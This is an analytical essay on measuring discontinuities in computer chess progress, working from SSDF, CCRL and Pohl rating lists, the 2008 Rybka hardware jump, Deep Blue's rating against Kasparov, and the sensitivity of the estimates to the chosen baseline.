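SSDF published no list after 2023, and long-run charts that depend on it, such as Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024), stop there too. That chart isn't an independent check on the earlier ratings either, because its leaders for 1985 to 2019 were copied by hand from a Chess.com video based mainly on SSDF's data.

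Other testers have carried on. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, rated Stockfish 19 at 3905 on November 27, 2026, and the newest development version of Stockfish at 3920. The difference between these ratings and Lc0's 3586 does not measure progress, because Pohl set the level of his list by assigning Stockfish 19 a rating of 3905. He avoids the word Elo because engines this strong have no "realistic" rating on the human scale.

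The level of the ratings is arbitrary, so different lists give the same program different numbers. CCRL, a group of testers that started in 2005 according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*, keeps separate ratings for games that begin with the pieces shuffled. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one CCRL list and 4093 on another. Pohl rates it at 3875.

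Rating differences between programs vary less from list to list than the ratings themselves, so engines that SSDF tested can be used to make rough estimates of Swedish ratings for newer ones. Stockfish 16 was rated 3582 on the last Swedish list and is rated 3811 on Pohl's, where the newest Stockfish is 109 points higher. That would put the newest version at about 3691 on the Swedish scale. A second estimate uses Dragon Komodo 3.3, which was rated 3568 on the Swedish list. Stockfish 18 is 95 points above it on both CCRL lists, which gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3663. The newest version on Pohl's list is 45 points above Stockfish 18, so this estimate comes to 3708.

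The two estimates agree better than they deserve to. SSDF had tested Stockfish 16 in only 200 games and Dragon 3.3 in 248, so either bridge could be off by about 50 points. Pohl also starts games from openings chosen to avoid draws, which probably stretches the gaps between engines. (Even so, 63% of the 39,000 games in the test ended in draws. Black won 41.)

On these figures, the best engine has gained between 105 and 122 points since the end of 2023. The average rate on the Swedish list up to then was 50.1 points a year, so the gain amounts to 2.1 to 2.4 years of progress in 2.9 years. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a gain of about 650 points, and the uncertainty in the bridge is far too small to account for the difference.

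Pohl's list can also be used to measure a trend without any conversion. All its versions of Stockfish run on identical computers with a single processor thread, so the rating differences between them come from the software alone. From Stockfish 16 in June 2023 to Stockfish 18 in January 2026, the rating rose by about 25 points a year. Stockfish 19 added 30 points in the next seven months, which is the largest gain between releases on the list and a discontinuity of 0.6 years.

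## The jump of 2008 and the reliability of the rating list

The top rating in the Swedish series rose 303 points in 2008, the only conspicuous jump in the series. A new program and a new test computer arrived together that year. SSDF's top-rated programs had run on single-core 1,200 MHz Athlon PCs since 2001. According to ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* (2008), critics complained that these machines were substandard, and the association began testing on four-core 2.4 GHz Intel PCs with a 64-bit operating system. Deep Rybka 3 led the list of September 26, 2008, with a rating of 3238. The 2007 leader, Rybka 2.3.1, had reached 2935 on an Athlon.

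Several years before the AI Impacts chess study, Grace (2013) tried to separate the two causes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She noted that the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points when SSDF changed machines. She then looked at two other lists, CCRL and CEGT (Chess Engine Grand Tournament), whose testers did not change hardware at the time. The top rating on both lists jumped when Rybka 3 appeared, but by roughly 120 points less than on the Swedish list. She concluded that the program and the computer had each produced a large jump.

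### Taking out the hardware

Subtracting the average hardware gain from the rise of 2008 leaves 183 points. At the previous rate of 56.7 points a year,

$$D_{2008} = \frac{303 - 120}{56.7} - 1 = 3.2 - 1 = 2.2$$

So the jump shrinks from 4.3 years ahead of trend to 2.2.

This calculation assumes that Deep Rybka 3 gained as much from the new computer as the average program did. SSDF later tested it on an Athlon too, so there is a direct comparison. The list that ChessBase published has four programs on both machines:

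| Program | Athlon, one core | Intel, four cores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Rybka 3 | 3066 | 3227 | 161 |
| Fritz 11 | 2919 | 3085 | 166 |
| Deep Shredder 11 | 2913 | 3043 | 130 |
| Junior 10.1 | 2857 | 2981 | 124 |

On the old Athlon machine, Deep Rybka 3 was 141 points above Rybka 2.3.1. If those 141 points are the software's share of the jump, the discontinuity is only 1.5 years. But SSDF had played only 190 games with Deep Rybka 3 on that machine, and the margin of error was about 50 points either way, so the software's share could easily be 183 points.

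The programs' unequal gains are unsurprising. The new PC had twice the clock speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, but a program needs suitable code to benefit from the extra cores or the 64-bit system. Grace estimated from CCRL's ratings of Rybka that each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60 points and the move to 64 bits about 30. In *CEGT* (2009), the 64-bit version of Stockfish 1.5.1 was rated 48 points above the 32-bit version, but there was no real difference between the two versions of Deep Shredder 12. Some of the "hardware" gain is therefore due to programmers who had learned to use several cores at once, and simple subtraction can't separate their contribution from that of the hardware.

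A more serious objection is that the subtraction removes hardware from only one side of the comparison. The previous rate of 56.7 points a year includes gains from faster machines since 1984, so comparing it with a gain from software alone understates how unusual the program was. Grace thought that hardware accounted for roughly half of all progress in chess programs, though her estimates were very noisy. That would leave about 28 points a year for software. In comments published by ChessBase in July 2002, SSDF reported that several programs had become 50 to 100 points stronger on the same hardware in almost three years, which fits this figure. Against a trend of 28 points a year, Deep Rybka 3 would be 4.0 or 5.5 years ahead, depending on whether its gain was 141 or 183 points.

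A better argument for the figure of about two years is that SSDF had kept its Athlons for seven years, so the 2008 upgrade delivered several years of hardware progress in one step. One can therefore spread the 120 points evenly over the seven years from 2002 to 2008 instead of deleting them. The 2007 leader's rating then rises by 103 points, to 3038, and the previous rate rises to 61.2 points a year. The gain in 2008 falls to 200 points, which puts that year's leader 2.3 years ahead of trend.

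| Treatment of the 2008 gain | Gain (points) | Previous rate (points per year) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 303 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| Average hardware gain removed | 183 | 56.7 | 2.2 |
| Hardware gain spread over seven years | 200 | 61.2 | 2.3 |
| Both programs on the old PC | 141 | 56.7 | 1.5 |
| Both programs on the old PC, software trend | 141 | 28 | 4.0 |
| Average hardware gain removed, software trend | 183 | 28 | 5.5 |

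No version comes close to ten years of progress. Rybka looks anywhere from somewhat to very remarkable, depending on which version is used.

### Rybka on the other lists

CCRL and CEGT ran both the old and the new Rybka on similar machines, so their results can be used to check how much of the jump came from software. *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* (2009) rated Rybka 3 at 3232 and an earlier version, Rybka 2.2n2, at 3110, both on four processors, a difference of 122 points with a margin of error of about 35. Schüle (2008), in *CEGT*, reported a smaller lead of around 80 points over the previous version after 633 games at 40 moves in two hours, the same time limit that SSDF used.

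At the old Swedish rate, a gain of 122 points would be a discontinuity of 1.2 years, and a gain of 80 points would be one of 0.4 years. Both gains are smaller than the jumps Grace saw in the top ratings, which were closer to 200 points. Her CEGT series came from games at 40 moves in four minutes, and differences between programs may be larger at such speeds. Still, Rybka 3 was a big improvement by every measure. Two new versions of Rybka, in 2006 and 2008, stand out in her graph, while twelve other changes of leader on the CCRL list between 2006 and 2013 barely show.

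The hardware on these lists was not perfectly constant either. In *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, fierz proposed using CCRL to isolate progress in software, but another forum member, Joost Buijs, objected that its testers own different computers. They adjust the thinking time to match a reference machine, based on how fast their computers run a program called Crafty. A program that benefits more than Crafty from a newer processor gets a small advantage. This is a reason to distrust differences of 10 or 20 points on the CCRL list, but it hardly explains a jump of 122 points.

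### Other changes of test machine

SSDF's earlier and later upgrades left marks too. For each one, programs that the association rated on both the old and the new machine give an estimate of what the machine was worth:

| First year-end leader on the machine | New machine | Programs rated on both | Average gain from the machine | Leader's gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 3 | 69 | 71 (two years) |
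| 1997 | Pentium, 200 MHz | 5 | 79 | 81 |
| 1999 | AMD K6-2, 450 MHz | 5 | 69 | 134 |
| 2001 | Athlon, 1,200 MHz | 13 | 90 | 102 |
| 2008 | Intel, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 4 | 145 | 303 |
| 2017 | AMD, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 1 | 79 | 40 |

Chess Tiger 14.0 led the list at the end of 2001, 102 points above the leader of 2000. Most of that gain came from the new machine, since the program was 85 points stronger on the Athlon than on the older K6-2. The figures for 2001 come from a January 2003 list in ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003).

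Nearly all of the leader's progress in 1995, 1997 and 2001 came from the faster computer, as did about half of it in 1999 and 2008. The 2017 upgrade fits this pattern less well. The only program in that row is Arasan 23.4, which SSDF tested years later, and the leader gained only 40 points in 2017 before gaining 96 in 2018. SSDF may have taken a while to test new programs on the faster machine, because it had few testers and a match takes weeks.

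The top rating rose by 1,272 points between the end of 1995 and the end of 2021. The five years in which the leader moved to a new test PC account for 660 of those points, an average of 132 a year. The average in the other 21 years was 29 points a year.

The top rating ran ahead of its trend in seven years. In four of them (1997, 1999, 2001 and 2008), SSDF introduced a new test PC. In 1990, the leader was Mephisto Portorose, the same program as the year before, but its manufacturer had moved it to a faster processor. The sixth year, 2018, followed an upgrade. Software alone pushed the top rating ahead of its trend only in 2006, when an earlier version of Rybka took the lead.

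A long enough delay between hardware upgrades could produce a false jump. But if hardware adds about 40 points a year, as Sonas estimated, SSDF would have had to keep the same machines for well over a decade to produce a ten-year discontinuity this way. Its longest wait between upgrades before 2008 was seven years.

### Cuts to the whole scale

SSDF also changed the numbers themselves. The cut of 100 points in 2000 was the last of several that it made to keep its ratings in line with human ones. The Chessprogramming wiki lists them:

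| Year | Points removed from every rating |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49, then another 23 |
| 1986 | 17–22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

Altogether, the association took away about 280 points, or five years of progress at the average rate. In *Interview mit dem Interviewer* (Mally, 1990), Göran Grottling, who started the list, suggested two reasons for the early cuts. The level may have been too high in 1984, or people may since have become used to playing against computers, which made it harder for a program to earn a high rating against them.

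The year-end table that AI Impacts used already has its ratings for the 1990s on the lowered scale. Old lists show how much further back the correction goes. The one in Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ [2/3]*, contains three earlier year-end leaders, and Mally's interview gives the 1990 rating of a fourth:

| Program | Leader in | Date of old list | Rating on old list | Rating in year-end table | Difference |
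|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mephisto Amsterdam | 1985 | April 1995 | 1926 | 1827 | 99 |
| Mephisto Dallas | 1987 | 1990 | 1994 | 1923 | 71 |
| Mephisto Vancouver | 1991 | April 1995 | 2234 | 2127 | 107 |
| Mephisto Genius 2.0 | 1993 | April 1995 | 2342 | 2235 | 107 |

The cut of 2000 explains differences of about 100 points, and small changes from later games can explain the rest. The most useful case is Mephisto Amsterdam, whose original rating in 1985 came before most of the early cuts. An uncorrected table would put it above 1926, not 99 points below, so the correction reaches back at least to 1985.

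The 1984 rating of 1631 matters more than the others because every previous rate is measured from it. But an error of 100 points in that rating would change the uncorrected 2008 discontinuity only to 4.0 or 4.8 years, depending on the error's direction, because the error is spread over 23 years of progress.

Without the corrections, the leader's rating would have appeared to fall 87 points, from 2694 on the old scale in 1999 to 2607 on the new one in 2000. That would put 2000 about 2.4 years behind the trend, when the true figure is 0.8. The cuts would also have lowered the average rate for all later years, making later gains look larger. With none of the cuts corrected, the previous rate at the end of 2007 would be about 44.5 points a year instead of 56.7, and the jump of 2008 would be 5.8 years.

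Some critics thought that lowering the level did not address the real problem. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the list exaggerated the differences between programs, so that the top ones were rated too high and the bottom ones too low compared with humans. Programs shared the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics, so a slightly better version could beat a slightly worse one very regularly. In the 1990 interview, Grottling discussed similar earlier claims. One editor of a computer chess magazine believed that play between computers doubled the true differences, and his successor put the factor at 1.25. Grottling found no sign of doubling in SSDF's results but thought a smaller effect was possible.

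For a measure in years, this dispute turns out not to matter much. Suppose that every true rating $x$ appears on the list as $a + bx$, where $a$ is an error in the level and $b$ a constant stretch. The gain and the previous rate then both contain the factor $b$, and $a$ drops out:

$$\frac{(a + bx_{\text{new}}) - (a + bx_{\text{last}})}{br} = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r}$$

A list that doubled every rating difference would give the same number of years. Only a change in the list's overall level or scale partway through the series would distort the result.

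At the start of 2012, the top engines on CEGT's 40/4 list all lost around 200 points at once. Grace suspected a change of method, since the software of 2011 still existed in 2012 and the best available play could not have become worse. She thought CEGT's jump of about the same size at the end of 2008 was real, rather than an error that the drop corrected, because CCRL and SSDF had jumps at the same time. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, attributed the last jumps in Grace's CCRL series to experiments with the rating method.

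An upward adjustment of 200 points would look like three or four years of progress. The CCRL and CEGT lists are therefore useful for comparing two programs on the same day, but their archived top ratings make a worse time series than the corrected Swedish table.

### Falling ratings, error bars and a missing year

After 2008, the top program on the Swedish list appears to get weaker. Deep Rybka 3's rating fell from 3238 to 3232 in 2009 and 3227 in 2010. Deep Rybka 4 replaced it in 2011 with a rating of 3216. A program doesn't lose its ability over time, and Grace remarked that such a fall "makes little sense as a model of the best abilities".

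The year-end table makes more sense as a series of estimates, since new leaders tend to lose points as they play more games. Shredder 9.0, for example, was rated 2821 after 704 games, according to ChessUSA's *SSDF Comments*, but appears in the year-end table for 2005 at 2808. SSDF denied in 1995 that new programs tended to lose points, because half of the 28 it had followed had gone up. It admitted that most of those that lost points had high ratings, but regarded this as chance. The year-end table contains only highly rated programs.

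The falls have almost no effect on the search for jumps. Each of the three years is between 1.1 and 1.2 years behind the trend. Each would be exactly one year behind if the record of 3238 were carried forward until Komodo passed it in 2013.

The choice of programs also played a part in the flat years, because the top of the list was the best program SSDF had tested, which was not always the best program in existence. In September 2010, Karlsson (2010) wrote in *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* that the association was still waiting for a new version of Deep Rybka 4. Progress continued lower down the list, where HIARCS 13.1 was 88 points stronger than Deep HIARCS 12. Houdini, which Grace described in 2013 as the top-rated chess program, never appears among the Swedish year-end leaders.

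The margins of error put a limit on how finely one can read any of these yearly figures. In the interview with Mally, Grottling complained that readers took the printed range for an absolute boundary. In fact two or three computers on a typical list lay outside it, and nobody could tell which. For 2008, the margins were about 34 points for Deep Rybka 3 and 24 for Rybka 2.3.1. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the discontinuity is

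$$\frac{\sqrt{34^2 + 24^2}}{56.7} \approx 0.7 \text{ years}$$

The uncorrected jump is therefore 4.3 years, plus or minus 0.7. The ratings would have to be wrong by more than 300 points, over seven times the combined margin of error, for the 2008 jump to have been ten years.

The gap in 1994 is just as harmless. SSDF published lists that year, and the Chessprogramming wiki links to two of them, so only the year-end table is incomplete. The leader gained 71 points from the end of 1993 to the end of 1995. If the whole gain had come in one year, that year would have been less than 0.1 years ahead of its trend. The leader at the end of 1994 could have been rated higher than the leader of 1995, since ratings sometimes fall. The best candidate is Genius 3.0 on a Pentium, which Pribut's list of April 1995 puts at 2439, or 2339 after the later cut. Even with that rating, 1994 would have been only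 about half a year ahead of its trend.

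## Deep Blue's own rating and what it does to the result

The errors in the Swedish list are too small to hide a ten-year jump among the programs that SSDF tested, but Deep Blue wasn't one of them. It belonged to a separate line of research machines, which ran on large computers or custom chips and were rated on their games against people. Judging whether Deep Blue was a jump requires a rating for it and a trend to compare it with, and both rest on very few games.

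### Ratings of the strongest machines

*HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988), by Hans Berliner, reviews the earlier rating records. Berliner led the team that built the chess computer HiTech at Carnegie Mellon University. The first record was set by Mac Hack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt, which reached about 1440 on the US scale in 1966–67. Northwestern University's Chess 4.x programs dominated the 1970s, starting at about 1600 and rising to about 1900 on a much faster computer, the Cyber 176. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Labs, then reached 2203. HiTech passed Belle in October 1985 and was rated about 2405 by July 1988.

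HiTech did not keep the record for long. That December, Feng-hsiung Hsu reported on the AIList Digest mailing list (1988) that the six-month-old Deep Thought had played 42 rated games and performed at about 2660 over 25 consecutive games. Its US rating rose to 2551, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives 2552. The only rating for its successor, Deep Thought 2, is the builders' own estimate in *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995), which is close to 2600 on the international scale, about 200 points below Kasparov.

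| Machine | Date | Rating | Scale | Rated games | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack VI | 1966–67 | about 1440 | US | not stated | Berliner |
| Chess 4.6 | late 1970s | about 1900 | US | not stated | Berliner |
| Belle | by 1983 | 2203 | US | not stated | Berliner |
| Cray Blitz | early 1980s | above 2200 | US | 25 or fewer | Regan |
| HiTech | July 1988 | about 2405 | US | 48 in the last year | Berliner |
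| Deep Thought | December 1988 | 2551 | US | 42 | Chessprogramming wiki, AIList Digest |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1995 | close to 2600 | international | not stated | Hsu and colleagues |

Cray Blitz, which ran on Cray supercomputers, has no exact figure because it won computer tournaments but, in Berliner's words, was "never able to do much" on the human scale. The dates are also slightly uncertain, since Hsu's two articles give different years, 1982 and 1983, for Belle's promotion to master.

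Hsu estimated in 1988 that US ratings ran 70 to 100 points above international ones. Subtracting 85 points, the middle of that range, from Deep Thought's US rating puts it at 2466 on the international scale.

Many published charts show a fuller history, but their numbers are hard to trace. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found no sources for two of them, by Hans Moravec and L. Stephen Coles. Coles's chart shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950, seven years before the first program that could play a complete game. Another chart, which Grace reprinted in 2013, takes most of its early ratings from Moravec, so it doesn't confirm his figures. Moravec rated Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750, according to Regan. The calculations below leave out these estimates because putting a margin of error on them would require knowing where they come from.

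### Deep Blue's score against Kasparov

Deep Blue played 12 games against Kasparov, six with each version of the machine. In 1997 it scored 3½ out of 6, a performance 58 points above Kasparov's rating. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives that rating as 2795, while Schaeffer and Plaat give 2820. The higher figure may include his excellent result at the Linares tournament shortly before the match. Deep Blue's performance rating is 2853 using the lower figure and 2878 using the higher one.

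The 1996 version of Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 against Kasparov, which corresponds to a performance 120 rating points below his. The builders' estimate for Deep Thought 2 implies that Kasparov was then rated about 2800, but Schaeffer and Plaat say his rating rose over the following year, so 2775 is more plausible. That gives the 1996 machine a performance rating of 2655.

The margin of error for 1997 follows from how much the six results varied. Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, for an average of 0.583 points a game. The variance of the results is

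$$s^2 = \frac{2 \times 1^2 + 3 \times 0.5^2 + 1 \times 0^2}{6} - 0.583^2 = 0.118$$

The standard error of the average is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.118}{6}} = 0.14$$

A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 27.5 percentage points of score. Around a score of 58%, each percentage point corresponds to about seven rating points, so the margin is roughly 200 points either way. Deep Blue's rating could have been anything from about 2650 to 3050.

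Even this margin is optimistic, because the variance is estimated from the same six games. The usual correction for small samples widens it to about 280 points. It would be wider still if Deep Blue had scored the same three and a half points with one draw instead of three.

These margins account only for luck, not for the possibility that Deep Blue would have done better or worse against other strong players, relative to their ratings, than it did against Kasparov. HiTech's record suggests caution here. In the year before July 1988, HiTech won all 15 of its games against players rated below 2200, but scored only one point in eight games against the top 50 players in the United States. Even if those eight opponents had averaged 2600, its performance rating against them would have been about 2260, well below the 2440 it achieved across all its US games. Eight games are too few to prove that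 HiTech was especially bad against elite players, but they do show that a rating from one kind of opponent can be misleading.

The human player's preparation also affects the result. Kasparov had studied all of Deep Thought's games before he beat it in 1989, and Hsu and colleagues thought this might have made him effectively 200 points stronger against it. That is as large as the statistical margin for the 1997 match. Berliner attributed much of HiTech's early rise to opponents who underestimated it. By 1988, about a third of players refused to face computers, and most of the others came well prepared.

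The moves provide more information than the results of so few games. Regan compared them with the choices of Rybka 3, a strong later program, and converted the quality of play into a rating. His estimate for Deep Blue in 1997 is 2850, with a margin of 190 points, based on 205 moves. The agreement with the performance rating is encouraging but partly coincidental. Regan's method rates the 1996 machine higher, at 2915, although it was slower and lost its match. It also rates Kasparov's play in 1997 at 2585, more than 200 points below his official rating. If he played that badly, a machine rated 2850 should have scored almost five points out of six. Regan warns that the method measures accuracy better than it measures the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent.

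The match alone makes it only about 70% likely that Deep Blue was stronger than Kasparov, because its 58-point lead has a margin of error of 200 points. AI Impacts accepts in its 2020 page that the match doesn't establish that Deep Blue was stronger, and dates the crossover from the Swedish list instead. The top program on that list first exceeded the best human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902.

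### Deep Blue in the Swedish series

The simplest way to test Deep Blue is to add it to the series that AI Impacts used. At the end of 1996 the Swedish leader stood at 2337, and the top rating had been rising by 58.8 points a year. If Deep Blue takes the place of the real leader for 1997, then

$$D = \frac{2853 - 2337}{58.8} - 1 = 8.8 - 1 = 7.8$$

Deep Blue comes out about eight years ahead of the trend, while the PC program that led the list was less than half a year ahead. A margin of 200 points in Deep Blue's rating corresponds to 3.4 years in either direction, so the range is 4.4 to 11.2 years, which includes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

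A different result in a single game could have changed the classification:

| Deep Blue's score out of 6 | Performance rating | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 2737 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 2795 | 6.8 |
| 3½ (actual score) | 2853 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 2915 | 8.8 |
| 4½ | 2986 | 10.0 |

Deep Blue would have counted as a moderate discontinuity under AI Impacts' rules if it had won the opening game instead of losing it. If it had lost the last game, its rating jump would have equaled less than six years of progress.

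The 1996 match is some evidence that the true figure is lower. The 1997 machine was about twice as fast, which by SSDF's rule of thumb is worth 70 points. Adding that to the 1996 performance gives 2725. Averaging this with the 1997 performance, weighted by their margins of error, gives about 2800, with a margin of 150 points. The discontinuity is then 6.9 years, with a range of 4.3 to 9.4. But this assumes that speed was the only improvement. The team had also made a new version of the chess chip, and anything it improved besides speed would raise the estimate.

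Later ratings on the list are consistent with a lead of this size. The list's top programs passed 2653, the bottom of Deep Blue's range, in 2001. They passed 2853 in 2006 and 3053 in 2008.

All of this treats Swedish ratings and human ratings as one scale. An error in the general level of the Swedish list doesn't cancel out here, because Deep Blue's rating comes from Kasparov's. On the scale SSDF used before its 100-point cut in 2000, the 1996 leader would have been rated 2437, and Deep Blue would have been only 6.1 years ahead.

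The lowered scale is probably the better one to use. In 2003 Deep Junior, a commercial program, drew a six-game match with Kasparov, so it performed at his rating, which never exceeded 2851. The top program on the Swedish list was rated 2791 at the end of that year. Six games are too few to calibrate a rating list, but the Swedish and human scales weren't hundreds of points apart.

### The lead that research machines already had

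A more basic problem with the figure of eight years is that it compares a research machine with commercial products. The 1997 machine used 480 custom chess chips, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). In his slides for a chip-design conference, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need to run 25 to 100 billion instructions a second to do the work of one chip.

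Research machines had been far ahead of commercial ones for years. Setting the best of them beside a Swedish leader from about the same time, with US ratings lowered by 85 points, shows how far:

| Research machine | Rating | Swedish leader | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, by 1983 | 2118 | Novag Super Constellation, 1984 | 1631 | 487 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | 2466 | Mephisto Dallas, 1987 | 1923 | 543 |
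| Deep Blue, 1997 | 2853 | Rebel 8.0, 1996 | 2337 | 516 |

The gap between the best research machine and the best commercial program was about 500 points each time. It may have been smaller, since one contributor to AIList Digest in 1988 put the best commercial machine of the day just above 2200, though without citing any games. A jump would have widened the gap, but in 1997 it wasn't noticeably wider than before. Commercial programs and research machines seem to have improved at similar rates.

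Deep Blue looks eight years ahead of the Swedish trend mainly because the series leaves out all of Deep Blue's predecessors. The calculation treats a lead that had existed since at least the early 1980s as if it had appeared in May 1997. If the series had included the 1996 version of Deep Blue, the gain in 1997 would have been 198 points instead of 516.

Some of the lead came from the chip's design as well as the number of chips. Hsu's slides describe a one-chip machine as a strong grandmaster and possibly a "super grandmaster", the builders' 1995 term for ratings above 2600. At 2600, a one-chip machine would have been 3.5 years ahead of the Swedish trend. Hsu thought a few faster chips plugged into a PC might be enough to beat Kasparov. If IBM had sold these chips on a card, SSDF could have tested it, and the jump might have appeared in the list.

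### Deep Blue against its predecessors

A fairer comparison uses only research machines. Starting the baseline period with Mac Hack in 1967 and ending it with the Deep Blue of 1996 gives a previous rate of

$$r = \frac{2655 - 1440}{29} = 41.9 \text{ points a year}$$

and a discontinuity of

$$D = \frac{2853 - 2655}{41.9} - 1 = 3.7 \text{ years}$$

The baseline could instead start with Deep Thought in 1988, on the grounds that the 1960s are too remote to matter. From there to the first Deep Blue, the rating rose by 104 points in eight years, or 13 a year. At that rate, the same gain of 198 points equals 15.2 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 14.2 years. The change of baseline therefore turns Deep Blue from a small jump into a moderate one, although its own rating stays the same.

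The second calculation mixes scales. Deep Thought's 2551 is a US rating, while both Deep Blue ratings are international, so part of its progress disappears in the change of units. With Deep Thought at 2466, the previous rate is 23.6 points a year and the discontinuity falls to 7.4 years. Replacing the 1996 Deep Blue with Deep Thought 2 as the last machine before the jump also makes a difference:

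| Baseline starts with | Baseline ends with | Discontinuity with US ratings unchanged (years) | Discontinuity with US ratings lowered by 85 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Hack, 1967 | Deep Thought 2, 1995 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Mac Hack, 1967 | Deep Blue, 1996 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | Deep Thought 2, 1995 | 34.1 | 11.2 |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | Deep Blue, 1996 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

An error of 85 points hardly changes the results from the long baseline, because it shifts the rate by only about three points a year when spread over almost 30 years. Over seven or eight years, the same error can double or halve the rate.

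Even on the corrected scale, Deep Thought's official rating may understate its strength, because official ratings change gradually and this one includes games by earlier versions. The figures for Deep Blue, by contrast, are performance ratings. Deep Thought's performance rating over 25 games was about 2660, or 2575 after the conversion. Using 2575, progress up to 1996 was 10 points a year, and the discontinuity is 18.8 years of progress.

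The rating of the 1996 Deep Blue has an even stronger effect, because it enters the formula twice. If it is too low, the gain in 1997 looks too large and the earlier progress looks too slow, and both errors increase the discontinuity. With Deep Thought kept at 2551, a true rating of 2750 for the 1996 machine would make the jump about three years, while 2600 would make it about 40. Both ratings are well within the 1996 match's margin of error of about 230 points. If the true rating was 2551 or lower, research machines made no progress between 1988 and 1996, and the measure has no meaning.

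The long baseline gives a steadier estimate, but it is still very uncertain. The difference between the two Deep Blue performances has a margin of about 300 points, or seven years of progress at 41.9 points a year. The estimate of 3.7 years therefore has a range from about four years behind the trend to 11 years ahead of it.

Forecasts from the time are a useful check because nobody could have chosen their baselines to fit Deep Blue. Berliner calculated in 1988 that the best machine had gained about 45 points a year since Mac Hack, and concluded that a computer could be world champion by 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Its performance that year was about 2938 on the US scale, around three years ahead of Berliner's trend line, which had reached about 2800. Deep Thought had also been about three years ahead of the line in late 1988, going by its official rating. This suggests that Deep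 Blue kept a lead its predecessor already had.

In 1990 Deep Blue's builders, Hsu and colleagues, projected that their next machine would examine a billion positions a second, play at a rating of 3400 and perhaps beat the world champion as early as 1992. Measured from Mac Hack, that would have been a jump of more than 15 years of progress. Deep Blue did not win until 1997, when it ran at a fifth of the projected speed and performed more than 400 points below the projected rating.

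The long baseline and Berliner's forecast favor a small jump of three or four years. They deserve more weight than the results that start in 1988, which change by decades when a single uncertain rating moves by 50 points. But a researcher who thought progress had slowed after Deep Thought would have some reason to prefer the recent trend, and could defend a jump of more than ten years. AI Impacts normally leaves out values this uncertain. Its published result covers commercial programs on standard test machines, and it remains sound for those. Whether Deep Blue itself was a small or a moderate jump remains open, and no further games can reduce the uncertainty in its rating.

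## How the choice of past trend changes the answer

Starting Deep Blue's baseline in 1988 instead of 1967 increased the jump from about four years of progress to 14. Some of that difference came from poor data. The Swedish list has a rating for nearly every year, so one can better test the baseline's effect by changing only the baseline and keeping the ratings the same.

### One list, many baselines

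| Year tested | Gain (points) | Baseline period | Previous rate (points per year) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 1984–1996 | 58.8 | 0.4 |
| 1997 | 81 | 1995–1996 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| 2006 | 94 | 1984–2005 | 56.0 | 0.7 |
| 2006 | 94 | 2003–2005 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| 2008 | 303 | 1984–2007 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| 2008 | 303 | 2002–2007 | 35.2 | 7.6 |
| 2014 | 54 | 1984–2013 | 55.5 | 0.0 |
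| 2014 | 54 | 2007–2013 | 51.0 | 0.1 |
| 2014 | 54 | 2008–2013 | 0.6 | 89.0 |

Rybka 1.2 raised the top rating by 94 points in 2006. That jump was less than one year ahead of the trend since 1984. But the top rating had gained only 17 points in the previous two years, or 8.5 points a year. At that rate, 94 points would have taken 11 years, so by this measure Rybka just passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

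The result for 2014 is absurd. Komodo gained 54 points that year, almost exactly the long-run average. Between 2008 and 2013, however, the top rating had risen from 3238 to 3241, or 0.6 points a year, so

$$D_{2014} = \frac{3295 - 3241}{0.6} - 1 = 90 - 1 = 89$$

If the baseline starts one year earlier, it includes the big gain of 2008, and the 89 years shrink to about three weeks.

The choice of baseline affects the forecast rating far less than it affects the years of progress. Extrapolating from 1984 gives a top rating of 2864 at the end of 2006, and extrapolating from 2003 gives about 2817. These forecasts are less than 50 points apart, and both were too low. But converting a jump to years means dividing by the previous rate, so halving that rate doubles the years of progress, and the number of years grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

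A difference of one rating point can then change the result greatly. If the 2013 leader had been rated one point lower, 2014 would have been a *large* discontinuity, of 137 years. If it had been rated three points lower, the previous rate would have been zero and the measure undefined. If it had been rated four points lower, the rate would have been negative, and 2014 would have counted as 291 years behind the trend even though the top rating rose by 58 points that year.

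These extreme cases are rare. For each of the 32 testable years up to 2018, the baseline can start at any earlier point except the one just before it, which makes 528 combinations. Five produce a jump of ten years or more, two for 2006 and three for 2014. Another 11 have a flat or falling baseline, so they give no meaningful answer. The other 512 give less than ten years. The jump is at most 8.2 years for 2008 and 1.6 years for 1997, whatever the starting point.

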